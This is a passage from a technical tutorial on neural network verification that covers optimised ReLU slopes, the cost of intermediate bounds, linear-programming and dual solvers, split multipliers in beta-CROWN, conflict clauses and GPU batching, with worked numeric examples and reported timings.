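| 1 | 0.75 | −1 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.05 |

Three gradient steps prove the property without a split. A fourth would loosen the bound, because the worst input is now x = 1 and the gradient would push α back up to 0.5. A verifier should therefore keep the best bound found so far. Smaller steps would bring α closer to its best value, 0.3.

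Optimisation helps only when α affects the bound. In the two-input network, the lower bound on f depends only on the upper lines, so no choice of α can improve the root's bound of −0.5. In deeper networks, most unstable ReLUs affect f with positive weights along some paths and negative weights along others. Slopes in early layers also affect the intermediate bounds of later layers, so gradient steps can tighten those bounds and shrink the relaxation. Xu and colleagues warn that the steps may not reach the best slopes, but the resulting bounds can still match or beat those from linear programming with unoptimised intermediate bounds.

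A step that improves only the bound on f takes about two passes, one to compute the bound and one to find the gradient. Xu and colleagues took 100 steps at the root and up to 10 in each later subproblem, stopping early if the bound became positive or stopped improving. Ten steps take about 20 passes, compared with one for fixed slopes. If nothing else took any time, the break-even rule from the previous section would require a lift equal to that from log2(20), or about 4.3, splits. In practice, the required lift is smaller because both methods also spend time choosing splits and computing intermediate bounds.

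In their tests, the optimisation steps saved far more time than they took. On the easy CIFAR-10 problems described earlier, leaving the slopes unoptimised raised the average time from 11.9 seconds to 587.1, slower than the older linear-programming verifier. For a deeper network, the average was 81.6 seconds with optimised slopes and 2,998.5 without, close to the time limit of 3,600 seconds. These timings are from 2020, on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti.

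### What the intermediate bounds cost

A verifier can also use back-substitution for the intermediate bounds, starting from each hidden neuron instead of from f. For a network with L layers of up to n neurons, Singh and colleagues give the computation for one neuron as proportional to n²·L, and Zhang, Weng and colleagues give the total for the network as proportional to L²·n³.

In a network with 1,000 inputs, five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, and one output, the first hidden layer needs no back-substitution because its inputs are already linear functions of x. Each neuron in the fifth layer needs two calculations that go back through four layers, each taking about four-fifths of a pass, so the whole layer needs about 1,600 passes. The table counts passes for the complete network.

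| Method | Bound on f | Limits for layer 5 | Limits for all hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2, including all limits | included | included |
| Backward linear, Wong–Kolter slope | 1 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Backward linear, CROWN or DeepPoly slope | 1 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Optimised slopes, 10 steps on f only | 20 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Optimised slopes, 10 steps on f and all limits | 20 | 32,000 | 80,000 |

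The number of passes measures arithmetic, so it overstates the differences in running time when the hardware can run many passes in parallel. In this network, the intermediate bounds still take thousands of times as much arithmetic as the bound on f. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) identifies back-substitution as the main bottleneck of DeepPoly.

Wong and Kolter instead run one pass through the network for every input, plus a partial pass for every unstable ReLU, starting from that ReLU's layer. This saves work if most ReLUs are stable, but they considered it completely infeasible for ImageNet-sized images.

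The difference in speed also affects training, where every step requires new bounds. Gowal and colleagues timed one run through the training data for a small MNIST network on a Titan Xp GPU. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds and training with interval bounds took 3.5. A later version of Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes, even though it used random projections to approximate part of the calculation.

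Verifiers can mix the methods to reduce this computing time. Singh and colleagues suggest back-substituting fully for only some neurons, or stopping at an earlier layer and inserting the limits already known there. Stopping immediately gives the interval bound, so the number of layers determines how long the verifier spends tightening each limit. A verifier can also compute both kinds of bound and keep the tighter one. De Palma and colleagues, in their paper on Lagrangian decomposition, describe how the verifier of Bunel and colleagues does this at each layer with interval bounds and Wong and Kolter's method. The interval bounds add only about two passes and sometimes give the tighter limit, as they did against CROWN's slope for ReLU(a1) − ReLU(a2).

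## Linear programming and dual solvers

A backward linear bound uses only one lower line for each unstable ReLU. The triangle relaxation uses both lower lines, and minimising f over it is a linear program, meaning a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. A general-purpose solver can find the exact minimum. The older verifier in the CIFAR-10 comparison ran such a solver on every subproblem. Dual solvers approach the same minimum in a series of quick steps and have a valid lower bound after each one.

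### The linear program

In the two-input network, let h1 and h2 be the outputs of the two ReLUs. The program minimises 2.5 − h1 − h2 subject to these constraints:

- x1 and x2 are between −1 and 1
- a1 = x1 + x2 and a2 = x1 − x2
- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ a1 and h1 ≤ (a1 + 2)/2
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ a2 and h2 ≤ (a2 + 2)/2

The last two lines describe the triangles. In general, an unstable ReLU with input a between l and u has the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h ≤ u·(a − l)/(u − l). A stable ReLU has h = a or h = 0.

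Adding the two upper limits gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, so the objective cannot fall below −0.5. It reaches −0.5 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where a1 = a2 = 1 and h1 = h2 = 1.5. The linear program therefore gives the same bound at the root as backward linear bounds. The second lower line doesn't tighten the bound, since the bound on f depends only on the upper lines.

Gurobi, a commercial solver, returns this minimum and a point that attains it, and the verifier can test that point as a candidate counterexample. Here the point is not a counterexample, because the network's real output at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 is 0.5. The solver also detects contradictory constraints, so the verifier can discard subproblems that contain no inputs.

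For the network with 1,000 inputs and five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the program has 11,000 variables and 5,000 equations, which contain about 5 million weights. It also has three inequalities for every unstable ReLU. Gurobi usually uses the simplex algorithm, which moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow and solves systems of linear equations at each move. This uses sparse linear algebra, which *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes as hard to accelerate on GPUs, so exact solvers mostly run on CPUs. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) notes that standard solvers also often treat a convolution as a general matrix and ignore its repeated structure.

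Stopping an exact solver early doesn't help much. Some methods approach the minimum from above, so an unfinished run may give a value too high to be a lower bound. The dual simplex algorithm approaches it from below, but each iteration is slow and the early bounds are loose.

### Any multipliers give a valid bound

The dual approach replaces some constraints with penalties in the objective. If a constraint requires two quantities to be equal, the penalty is their difference times a number called a *multiplier*. For any real input to the network, the two quantities are equal, so the penalty is zero and the value of f is unchanged. The new problem still includes every real input, so its minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum for any multiplier, positive or negative. A solver can therefore adjust the multipliers to raise the bound, stop at any time, and keep the best bound so far.

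*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth et al., 2018) applies Lagrangian relaxation to all the equations that connect the network's variables. Each equation that computes a neuron's input from the previous layer gets a multiplier μ, and each equation h = ReLU(a) gets a multiplier λ. Only the ranges of the variables remain as constraints, so the solver can minimise over each layer separately.

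In the example, let both neurons have the same μ and the same λ. The bound is 2.5 plus the minima of these terms:

- (λ − 1)·h for each neuron, with h between 0 and 2
- μ·a − λ·ReLU(a) for each neuron, with a between −2 and 2
- −2μ·x1 for the inputs

The first is smallest at one end of its range, the second at −2, 0 or 2, and the third at x1 = 1 or −1. No step needs a linear-programming solver.

| μ | λ | Both h terms | Both a terms | Input term | Lower bound |
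|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −4 | −2 | −1 | −4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |

All four bounds are valid. Setting every multiplier to zero gives the interval bound, and the last row reaches the linear program's value. The table follows De Palma and colleagues' version, which has a free λ for every ReLU. The original method leaves λ free in earlier layers but fixes it at its best value in the last hidden layer, which is the only hidden layer in this network.

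Dvijotham and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks, the best multipliers always give the value of the triangle linear program. Their method uses the true ReLU function, but it only has to check the inputs l, 0 and u. The points on the ReLU at these inputs are the corners of the triangle, and a linear function over a triangle reaches its minimum at a corner. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to many other activation functions. Therefore, no choice of multipliers in this family can give a tighter bound than the linear program, as long as the intermediate bounds stay the same.

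### Keeping a neuron's input and output together

Lagrangian decomposition, which Bunel, De Palma and colleagues introduced for this problem in 2020, drops fewer constraints. It makes two copies of every ReLU input, one computed by the previous layer and one fed into the ReLU. The solver drops only the requirement that the two copies are equal, and gives each pair a multiplier ρ. Each ReLU's input and output must still lie together in its triangle.

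With the same ρ for both neurons of the example, the bound is

2.5 + 2·min(ρ·a − h) − 2·|ρ|,

where the minimum is over the triangle with corners (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). For ρ = 0.5, the smallest value of ρ·a − h is −1, so the bound is 2.5 − 2 − 1 = −0.5.

The third row of the earlier table has the same multiplier, μ = 0.5, but a bound of only −2.5. With λ = 0.5, Lagrangian relaxation splits 0.5·a − h into two parts and minimises them separately. The first part, 0.5·a − 0.5·ReLU(a), is smallest at a = −2, and the second, −0.5·h, is smallest at h = 2. Each neuron therefore contributes −2, even though a ReLU with input −2 outputs 0, not 2. The decomposition minimises over a and h jointly, so each neuron contributes only −1.

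The same argument works for every unstable ReLU in a deeper network. The sum of two separate minima is never greater than the minimum of the sum, so the decomposition's bound at ρ = μ is at least as high as the relaxation's bound for any λ. De Palma and colleagues also show that the two bounds are equal if λ is the weight obtained by passing the next layer's multipliers back through the network (1 in the example). The decomposition in effect always uses this λ and searches only over the other multipliers. Both methods have the same best bound, so the decomposition's advantage is speed.

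### Improving the multipliers

The simplest solver for the decomposition is *supergradient ascent*. Each iteration finds the values that minimise the current objective, then updates ρ for every ReLU input by the difference between its two copies times a step size. This raises ρ if the copy going into the ReLU is larger and lowers it if that copy is smaller. An iteration takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the network, because it uses similar matrix multiplications.

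Here is the method on the example, starting from ρ = 0 with a step size of 0.25. When several inputs are equally good, the solver picks x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

| Step | ρ | Copy going into the ReLU | Copy from the inputs | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 or −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

Two steps reach the best possible bound, and the third makes it much worse. At ρ = 0.5, the corners (2, 2) and (−2, 0) are equally good, and choosing the first pushes ρ too far. This is why supergradient methods need steps that shrink over time. De Palma and colleagues use Adam, a common optimiser for training neural networks, and steadily reduce its step size.

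The solver can also start from a better point than zero. De Palma and colleagues proved that for every backward linear bound, some set of multipliers gives the same bound, and that one backward pass is enough to find them. In the example, the coefficient of each a in back-substitution is −0.5. Reversing the sign gives ρ = 0.5, so the solver starts at the optimum. In deeper networks the solver can usually still improve the starting bound, and if it keeps the best bound it finds, its result is never looser than the fast method's.

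The *proximal* solver adds another penalty, proportional to the squared difference between the copies. This lets a copy settle between two corners. In the example at ρ = 0.5, every point on the upper line is equally good without this penalty. The penalty favours a = 1, which matches the copy from the inputs. The two copies are then equal, so ρ stays at 0.5. The values a = 1 and h = 1.5 also solve the linear program.

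The penalty makes the minimisation harder, because the solver can no longer just check the corners. De Palma and colleagues solve it approximately, one layer at a time. They find the best corner for a linear approximation of the objective, then move part of the way towards it. A formula gives the best distance to move, but the user still has to choose the strength of the penalty. The final bound is valid even though the minimisation is approximate, because the solver computes that bound from the multipliers without the penalty.

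Each proximal iteration takes longer than a supergradient iteration, so De Palma and colleagues gave the three methods equal time in their branch-and-bound tests by running 100 proximal iterations, 160 supergradient iterations on the decomposition, and 260 on the Lagrangian relaxation.

### Optimised slopes and the linear program

Optimising the slopes α is another way to solve the same dual problem. Suppose a ReLU output h has a positive weight c in f. The linear program requires both h ≥ a and h ≥ 0. Multiplying the first constraint by α·c and the second by (1 − α)·c, then adding them, gives

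c·h ≥ α·c·a,

which is the lower line with slope α. Choosing a slope between 0 and 1 is therefore the same as choosing how to divide the weight between the two constraints. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) writes the dual of the linear program in this form, with one free α per unstable ReLU. A fixed slope is one valid choice, and the best slopes give the linear program's value.

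The two values agree on the one-input network from the previous section, whose output is ReLU(x) − 0.3·x + 0.1. The linear program uses both lower lines and finds the true minimum of 0.1. The backward linear bound also reaches 0.1 at its best slope, α = 0.3.

The equivalence requires both methods to use the same intermediate bounds. It also generally fails after a split, because the linear program can include the split condition as a constraint, while slope optimisation has no multiplier for it. Gradient steps may also miss the best slopes, because in a deep network the bound contains products of slopes from different layers. Dvijotham and colleagues criticise Wong and Kolter's form of the dual for this reason. Their own dual problem is convex, so a subgradient method with suitably shrinking steps approaches the optimum. In practice, speed may matter more than this guarantee. Xu and colleagues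 write that optimising slopes can be one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program, and that Lagrangian decomposition typically needs hundreds of iterations on a single subproblem.

Optimised slopes can also beat the linear program if they improve the intermediate bounds at the same time. Let z be the output of the one-input network, and feed it into another layer to obtain

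g = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) − 0.9.

The true range of z is 0.1 to 0.8. Both ReLUs are therefore always active, and g is 0.1 everywhere. With CROWN's slope of α = 1, however, the lower limit on z is −0.6, so ReLU(z) looks unstable. Its upper line is (4z + 2.4)/7, and the linear program gives

g ≥ z + 0.1 − (4z + 2.4)/7 = (3z − 1.7)/7 ≥ −0.2.

The last step uses z ≥ 0.1, which follows from the first layer's triangle. An exact solver fails to prove the property, even though its constraints imply that z is positive, because the upper line still depends on the old limit of −0.6. Optimising α only for the bound on g also gives −0.2 at best.

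If the verifier also optimises α for the lower limit on z, three gradient steps raise that limit to 0.05, as in the earlier table. ReLU(z) is then stable, and the bound on g is exactly 0.1. The linear program can't make this improvement in one solve, because treating l and u as variables would make the upper line's formula nonlinear.

Xu and colleagues show the same effect on a real network. The linear program first gave a much tighter bound than back-substitution with slopes from a simple rule. After some gradient steps on the slopes and intermediate bounds together, back-substitution gave the tighter bound. A new linear program built from the improved intermediate bounds was slightly tighter still. The gain therefore came from better intermediate bounds, which also help an exact solver. An exact solver could compute these bounds itself, but it would have to solve two linear programs per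 unstable ReLU.

### Measurements on single bounds

De Palma and colleagues compared these methods on a convolutional network with 6,244 ReLUs, trained on CIFAR-10 to resist attacks. For each test image, they bounded the difference between the right label's score and each of the nine others, allowing every pixel to change by up to 12/255. They used the same intermediate bounds throughout, taking the better of those from CROWN and from Wong and Kolter's method at each layer. The fast methods and dual solvers ran on one Nvidia Titan V GPU, while Gurobi ran on four cores of an Intel i9-7900X processor. They measured tightness by comparing each bound with the exact optimum of the linear program.

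Interval bounds were the fastest to compute but consistently very loose. CROWN took about as long as Wong and Kolter's method, but its bounds were much tighter on average. Gurobi found the optimum but was extremely slow, even though it started each of an image's nine linear programs from the previous one's solution. The dual solvers were between CROWN and Gurobi in both speed and tightness. A few iterations improved the bounds on the images where CROWN had done worst, and longer runs tightened the average bound considerably.

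The team also tested Gurobi with a time limit, stopping it at the first dual simplex iteration to finish after the time needed for 400 proximal iterations. This made the bounds much worse and saved no noticeable time, because each simplex iteration takes so long. A dual solver can stop after any of its much shorter iterations, which gives far more control over the verifier's running time.

With equal running time, supergradient ascent gave consistently better bounds on the decomposition than on the Lagrangian relaxation. Evaluating the final multipliers from the Lagrangian relaxation in the decomposition improved the bounds, as the theory predicts, but optimising the decomposition from the start usually worked better. The proximal solver had the best average. In their 2020 paper, Bunel and colleagues found an even larger advantage for the decomposition on a network with ordinary training.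 For some of that network's properties, the Lagrangian relaxation still gave rather loose bounds after 1,040 iterations.

These results compare complete implementations, so they don't separate the benefit of the dual method from that of the GPU. De Palma and colleagues say that the ability to use a GPU is a big part of the advantage over standard solvers. The dual solvers and CROWN ran on the same GPU, which makes that comparison fairer, and the dual solvers took about 1,000 times as long. If no other work took any time, the break-even rule would require them to raise the bound as much as ten splits would. Single-bound tests can't show whether they do, but De Palma and colleagues found that the extra tightness was crucial for finishing complete searches faster.

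Even an exact solution of the linear program may leave a large gap. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve such programs exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The largest perturbation they could prove safe was only slightly larger than with Wong and Kolter's method. The smallest perturbation that produced a successful attack was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the one they proved safe. Part of that gap may come from weak attacks, but the team also saw little improvement when it compared robust error with exact answers. Their tests did not use splitting, though, and even a small improvement in the bound can be worthwhile in a large search tree.

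### Linear-programming solvers on GPUs

General-purpose solvers have also begun to run on GPUs. Many build on PDLP, which *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes as potentially competitive with the best existing solvers. PDLP uses the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which alternates small steps in the variables with small steps in the multipliers. Its main operations are multiplications by the constraint matrix and its transpose, so it avoids solving the systems of equations that make simplex iterations slow. *cuPDLPx* (2025) is a more recent GPU solver of this kind.

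*Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* (2026) reports that PDHG iterations on large linear programs ran roughly 40 times faster on an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU than on an AMD EPYC 4364P processor. Lu and Tang (2026), in *H-PDLP*, present a GPU solver that can also prove that a linear program is infeasible, which a verifier needs in order to discard empty subproblems after conflicting splits. *B³-PWL* (2026) moves closer to branch and bound with a PDHG method that solves batches of linear programs on a GPU. It notes that GPU-based branch and bound has been particularly successful in neural network verification, through linear bounds and batched gradient steps.

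These solvers are designed for general linear and integer programs, so their results don't show how they compare with dual solvers designed for neural networks. On the triangle linear program, multiplying by the constraint matrix and its transpose takes about as much arithmetic as a forward and a backward pass through the network. A PDHG iteration should therefore take roughly as long as an iteration of supergradient ascent on the decomposition, so PDHG would be faster only if it reached a useful bound in fewer iterations.

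PDHG satisfies the constraints only up to a small error, so the objective value at its current point may be slightly above the true minimum, and a verifier could not safely use it as a lower bound. The verifier can instead compute the bound implied by the multipliers, as dual solvers do. That bound is valid even if the solver stops early. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) still uses this property for a relaxation with additional constraints, where any slopes and any non-negative multipliers for those constraints give a valid lower bound.

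## What cheap bounds lose when a ReLU is split

Splitting a ReLU makes it linear in each subproblem and excludes inputs on the other side of the split. A linear program can keep the split condition as a constraint, but plain backward linear bounds drop it and minimise over the whole input box, including inputs that belong to the other subproblem.

### Minimising over the wrong inputs

Take one input x between −1 and 1, and a network whose output is

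f = 2·ReLU(x) − x + c − 0.5,

where c is a constant. This is the same as |x| + c − 0.5, so the minimum is c − 0.5, at x = 0.

In the child with x ≤ 0, the ReLU outputs 0, so f = c − x − 0.5 and its minimum is c − 0.5. The backward linear bound is only c − 1.5 because it is evaluated at x = 1, which the split has ruled out. The child with x ≥ 0 has the same problem at x = −1. If c = 1, the true minimum is 0.5, but both children have a bound of −0.5 and there is no ReLU left to split.

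Splitting can even make the bound worse. Before the split, a lower line with slope α = 0.5 cancels the −x and gives the exact minimum, but after the split the ReLU has no slope to adjust. A verifier can keep the parent's bound in such cases, but then the split doesn't improve the bound.

A multiplier can restore the missing condition. In the child with x ≤ 0, the term β·x is zero or negative for any β ≥ 0. Adding it to f cannot raise the value at any input in the child, so

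f ≥ c − 0.5 − x + β·x ≥ c − 0.5 − |β − 1|.

With β = 0 this is the plain bound, c − 1.5, and with β = 1 it is c − 0.5, which is exact. β can't be negative because the condition is an inequality, whereas the multipliers for equations in the previous section could have either sign.

Here the verifier could also have shrunk the box to [−1, 0], because the split is on the input itself. Most ReLUs take a weighted sum of several inputs, so a split cuts the box at an angle and leaves a region that is not a box. How much the bound loosens depends on where the worst corner of the box lies. The bounds for the two-input network did not loosen, because in each subproblem a worst corner satisfied the split conditions or lay on their boundary.

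### Contradictory splits

Suppose the network has another ReLU, with input x − 0.5, and the verifier reaches a subproblem with the conditions x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. No input satisfies both, so the subproblem is empty and the verifier should close it. A verifier that uses only plain linear bounds cannot detect this, and if the bound is negative, it keeps splitting the empty subproblem.

Let f still be c − x − 0.5 in this subproblem. With one multiplier for each condition, the bound is

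c − 0.5 − x + β1·x + β2·(0.5 − x) ≥ c − 0.5 + 0.5·β2 − |β1 − β2 − 1|.

Setting β1 = β2 + 1 removes the last term and leaves c − 0.5 + 0.5·β2. This bound grows without limit as β2 increases, which proves that the subproblem is empty. The verifier closes the subproblem as soon as the bound is positive, so it doesn't have to detect that the growth is unlimited. For c = 0, the bound is positive once β2 is greater than 1.

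### A search that ends without an answer

Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound on ReLUs is incomplete if it uses only plain backward linear bounds. Their counterexample has two hidden neurons that both receive x, again between −1 and 1, and the output is the first neuron's ReLU minus the second's. The output is always 0, so it is never negative and the property holds. Splitting both neurons gives four subproblems:

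| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs that qualify | f | Plain bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | x ≥ 0 | 0 to 1 | x − x | 0 |
| x < 0 | x < 0 | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x < 0 | x ≥ 0 | none | −x | −1 |
| x ≥ 0 | x < 0 | none | x | −1 |

The search has no ReLUs left to split, but two subproblems are still open, so it can neither prove the property nor find a counterexample. Split multipliers close both. In the third row they give a bound of −|β1 − β2 − 1|, which is 0 at β1 = 1 and β2 = 0, and 0 is enough to close the subproblem. The bound stops at 0 instead of going to infinity because using multipliers relaxes x < 0 to x ≤ 0, so x = 0 satisfies both conditions.

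The same paper also proves that the search becomes complete if a linear program detects every empty subproblem that has no ReLUs left to split. This works because the network is linear on each nonempty subproblem with no ReLUs left to split, so the linear bound there is exact.

That step holds only if the bound is a minimum over the subproblem's own inputs. In the |x| example with c = 1, neither child is empty, yet both plain bounds stay at −0.5. The root doesn't close either with CROWN's slope of 1, so a search that used linear programs only to detect empty subproblems would end without an answer. Xu and colleagues' verifier avoids this because, when it falls back on a linear program, it also computes a new bound on f with the split conditions among the constraints.

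### Multipliers inside back-substitution

β-CROWN, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, brings the split conditions into the linear bound itself. It adds one operation to back-substitution. At each layer, once the verifier has replaced every ReLU with a linear function of its input z, it subtracts β·z for each split neuron with the condition z ≥ 0 and adds β·z for each one with z < 0. It then continues to the previous layer as usual.

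This operation never raises the value at a point that satisfies the splits, so every choice of non-negative multipliers gives a valid bound. At the inputs, the result is a linear function whose coefficients and constant depend on the multipliers. The usual formula gives its minimum over the box, and gradient steps adjust the multipliers to raise that minimum, with any negative multiplier reset to 0. If all the multipliers are 0, the result is the ordinary CROWN bound.

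The calculation introduces the multiplier at the split neuron, before working back through earlier layers. The multiplier's terms can therefore cancel with those of f on the way to the inputs, as opposite effects do in ordinary back-substitution.

Wang and colleagues proved that, with fixed intermediate bounds, optimising the slopes and split multipliers together gives exactly the optimum of the triangle linear program with the split conditions included. Optimised slopes alone stop matching the linear program after the first split, and adding the multipliers restores the match.

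They also proved that branch and bound with this method is complete without any linear program. Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, no slopes remain and the bound is a concave function of the multipliers. Gradient steps can then reach its maximum, provided the verifier chooses each step's length by a line search, which tries different lengths until one improves the bound enough. On an empty subproblem, the bound eventually rises above any upper limit on the minimum. Most real searches finish or run out of time before they split every unstable ReLU.

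### What the multipliers cost

The extra operation takes little arithmetic. In the earlier network with 1,000 inputs and five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, one backward pass takes about 5 million multiplications. The split multipliers require at most one addition per hidden neuron, which comes to 5,000 if the verifier has split every ReLU.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of gradient steps. Wang and colleagues ran 20 iterations of Adam per subproblem, updating slopes and multipliers together, which takes about 40 passes for the bound on f. A verifier that already optimises slopes can add the multipliers to the same iterations with almost no extra computation, so by the break-even rule even a very small lift is worthwhile.

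Twenty iterations may not be enough to expose a contradiction. Adam moves a variable by roughly its learning rate at each step if the gradient keeps the same sign. The learning rate for the multipliers started at 0.05 and fell by 2% per iteration, so a multiplier that starts at 0 can reach only about 0.83. In the contradictory example, β1 would reach about 0.83 while β2 stayed at 0, and the bound would be about c − 0.67. For c = 0.5, the empty subproblem would stay open. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete convergence can leave an empty subproblem undetected. This can slow verification but never produces a false proof.

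### Results with and without the multipliers

Wang and colleagues tested the slopes and multipliers separately on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. They ran the tests on an Nvidia RTX 3090 GPU in 2021. The table gives average times for the version that also optimised intermediate bounds.

| Variables optimised | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
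|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes only | 163.7 s, 4 timeouts | 149.0 s, 4 timeouts | 8.6 s, no timeouts |
| Split multipliers only | 163.0 s, 4 timeouts | 89.2 s, 2 timeouts | 8.4 s, no timeouts |
| Both | 118.2 s, 3 timeouts | 78.3 s, 2 timeouts | 5.7 s, no timeouts |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the multipliers matter more than the slopes. But the averages for the Base and Wide networks depend heavily on a few properties. If a timeout counts as the full hour, each one adds 36 seconds to the average. On the Wide network, timeouts account for 144 of the 149.0 seconds with slopes only, and for 72 of the 78.3 seconds with both. Nearly all of the saving comes from two properties that the verifier could finish only with the multipliers. On the Base network, one fewer timeout accounts for 36 of the 45 seconds saved.

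The Deep network gives a cleaner comparison because every run finished. Using the multipliers as well as the slopes reduced the average number of branches from 65.7 to 41.1, a factor of 1.6, and the time by a factor of 1.5. This fits the estimate that the multipliers add little to the time each subproblem takes. On the Base network, the average number of branches rose from about 160,000 to 208,000, even though the time fell. Those averages include runs that hit the time limit, with only the branches explored by then, so they don't measure the size of a finished tree.

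Another test used seven networks with 200 images each and stopped the search after three minutes. Wang and colleagues turned off the multipliers in their own code to imitate the verifier of Xu and colleagues. The full version proved more images robust on six networks and the same number on the seventh. The largest gain was on a CIFAR-10 network, where the share of images proved robust rose from 33.0% to 41.5% and the average time fell from 79 to 50 seconds. Part of the difference may come from the choice of splits, if the imitation also used Xu and colleagues' simpler splitting rule.

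### Solving for a multiplier exactly

Verifiers still use these multipliers. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winner of the 2026 competition handles split constraints through β-CROWN. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) verify neural networks that control physical systems, and give the same reason for needing the multipliers: plain linear bounds may not get tighter after a split. The multipliers also work with other relaxations. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) replaces the bounding method inside α,β-CROWN, but still adds one β per split and optimises it together with the new method's multipliers.

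Gradient steps are not the only way to choose β. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, find the best value of a single multiplier exactly. Suppose a subproblem has f = 1 − x1 − x2, both inputs are between −1 and 1, and the split condition is 2·x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Adding β times the left side gives

f ≥ 1 + (2β − 1)·x1 + (β − 1)·x2 ≥ 1 − |2β − 1| − |β − 1|.

This bound is piecewise linear in β, with breakpoints where one of the coefficients is zero, at β = 0.5 and β = 1. It rises from −1 at β = 0 to 0.5 at β = 0.5, then falls to 0 at β = 1. The best bound is therefore 0.5, and the verifier can find it by sorting the breakpoints and stopping at the one where the slope turns negative. With n inputs, there are at most n breakpoints to sort.

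Zhou and colleagues also have a faster method that uses the split to shrink the box. Since x2 is at least −1, the condition implies x1 ≤ 0.5, but it doesn't narrow the range of x2. The bound over the smaller box is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is better than the plain bound of −1 but not enough to close the subproblem.

In deeper layers, a neuron's input z is not a linear function of x, so the split condition isn't linear in x either. Zhou and colleagues replace z with one of its linear bounds. For example, if z ≥ 0, then any upper bound on z must also be at least 0. This condition is weaker than the split, and it doesn't allow the cancellation in earlier layers that β-CROWN gets by adding the multiplier at the neuron itself. But the verifier can reuse the same condition to tighten the limits of many hidden neurons, while running β-CROWN separately for each one would be too slow. *The 6th International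 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists this method as new in α,β-CROWN that year.

With several splits, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, one round of adjustments took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten simplex iterations. The average errors were similar, at 0.00085 and 0.0007 respectively.

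However, adjusting one multiplier at a time can get stuck. For the contradictory conditions x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5, it stops at β1 = 1 and β2 = 0 with a bound of c − 0.5, because the bound rises further only if both multipliers grow together. Shrinking the box finds this contradiction, because the new upper limit on x is 0 and the lower limit is 0.5. But shrinking can miss a contradiction between conditions whose boundaries aren't parallel to the box's sides. For x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5, one round only raises the lower limit of each input to −0.5.

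### Remembering contradictions

A contradiction found in one subproblem can rule out others. If one neuron's split condition is x ≤ 0 and another's is x ≥ 0.5, every subproblem with both conditions is empty. Some verifiers record such a combination as a *conflict clause*, a rule that at least one of the listed conditions must be false. These clauses also cover combinations that some inputs satisfy, as long as none of those inputs can violate the property.

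Shorter clauses rule out more combinations of splits. Suppose the verifier has split 12 neurons on the way to an infeasible subproblem, and only two of the splits contradict each other. A clause that lists all 12 conditions excludes one of the 4,096 combinations for those neurons, while a clause that lists only the two excludes 1,024. *PICID* (2025) describes how to shorten clauses by working backwards through the proof that a subproblem is infeasible and keeping only the split conditions that the proof used.

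*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses clauses from one verification problem in the next. This is valid if the network is the same and the new problem allows no inputs or outputs that the old one excluded. A verifier that tests robustness on a series of shrinking boxes around the same image can keep every clause it has learned, because a combination that was impossible in the larger box is also impossible in the smaller one.

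## Bounding many subproblems at once on a GPU

During a search, a verifier usually has many open subproblems, and it can bound each one independently. On a GPU, it can bound hundreds of them together in a *batch*. Batching greatly reduces the average time per subproblem, but it doesn't tighten the bounds.

### Many bounds in one multiplication

A backward linear bound starts as a row of coefficients, which the verifier multiplies by one weight matrix after another. All subproblems share the network's weights and differ only in their splits and intermediate bounds, which affect the lines that replace the ReLUs. To bound several subproblems together, the verifier stacks their rows into one matrix.

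In the two-input network, the first two children, a1 < 0 and a1 ≥ 0, each get one row of coefficients. Since f = 2.5 − ReLU(a1) − ReLU(a2), both rows start as (−1, −1). The ReLU step multiplies each entry by the slope of that neuron's line, which for a1 is 0 in the first child and 1 in the second, and for a2 is 0.5 in both. The upper line for a2 also lowers the constant from 2.5 to 1.5. A single multiplication by the weights then turns both rows into coefficients of x1 and x2.

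| Subproblem | Row after the ReLU step | Row after the weights | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 < 0 | (0, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 |
| a1 ≥ 0 | (−1, −0.5) | (−1.5, −0.5) | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 |

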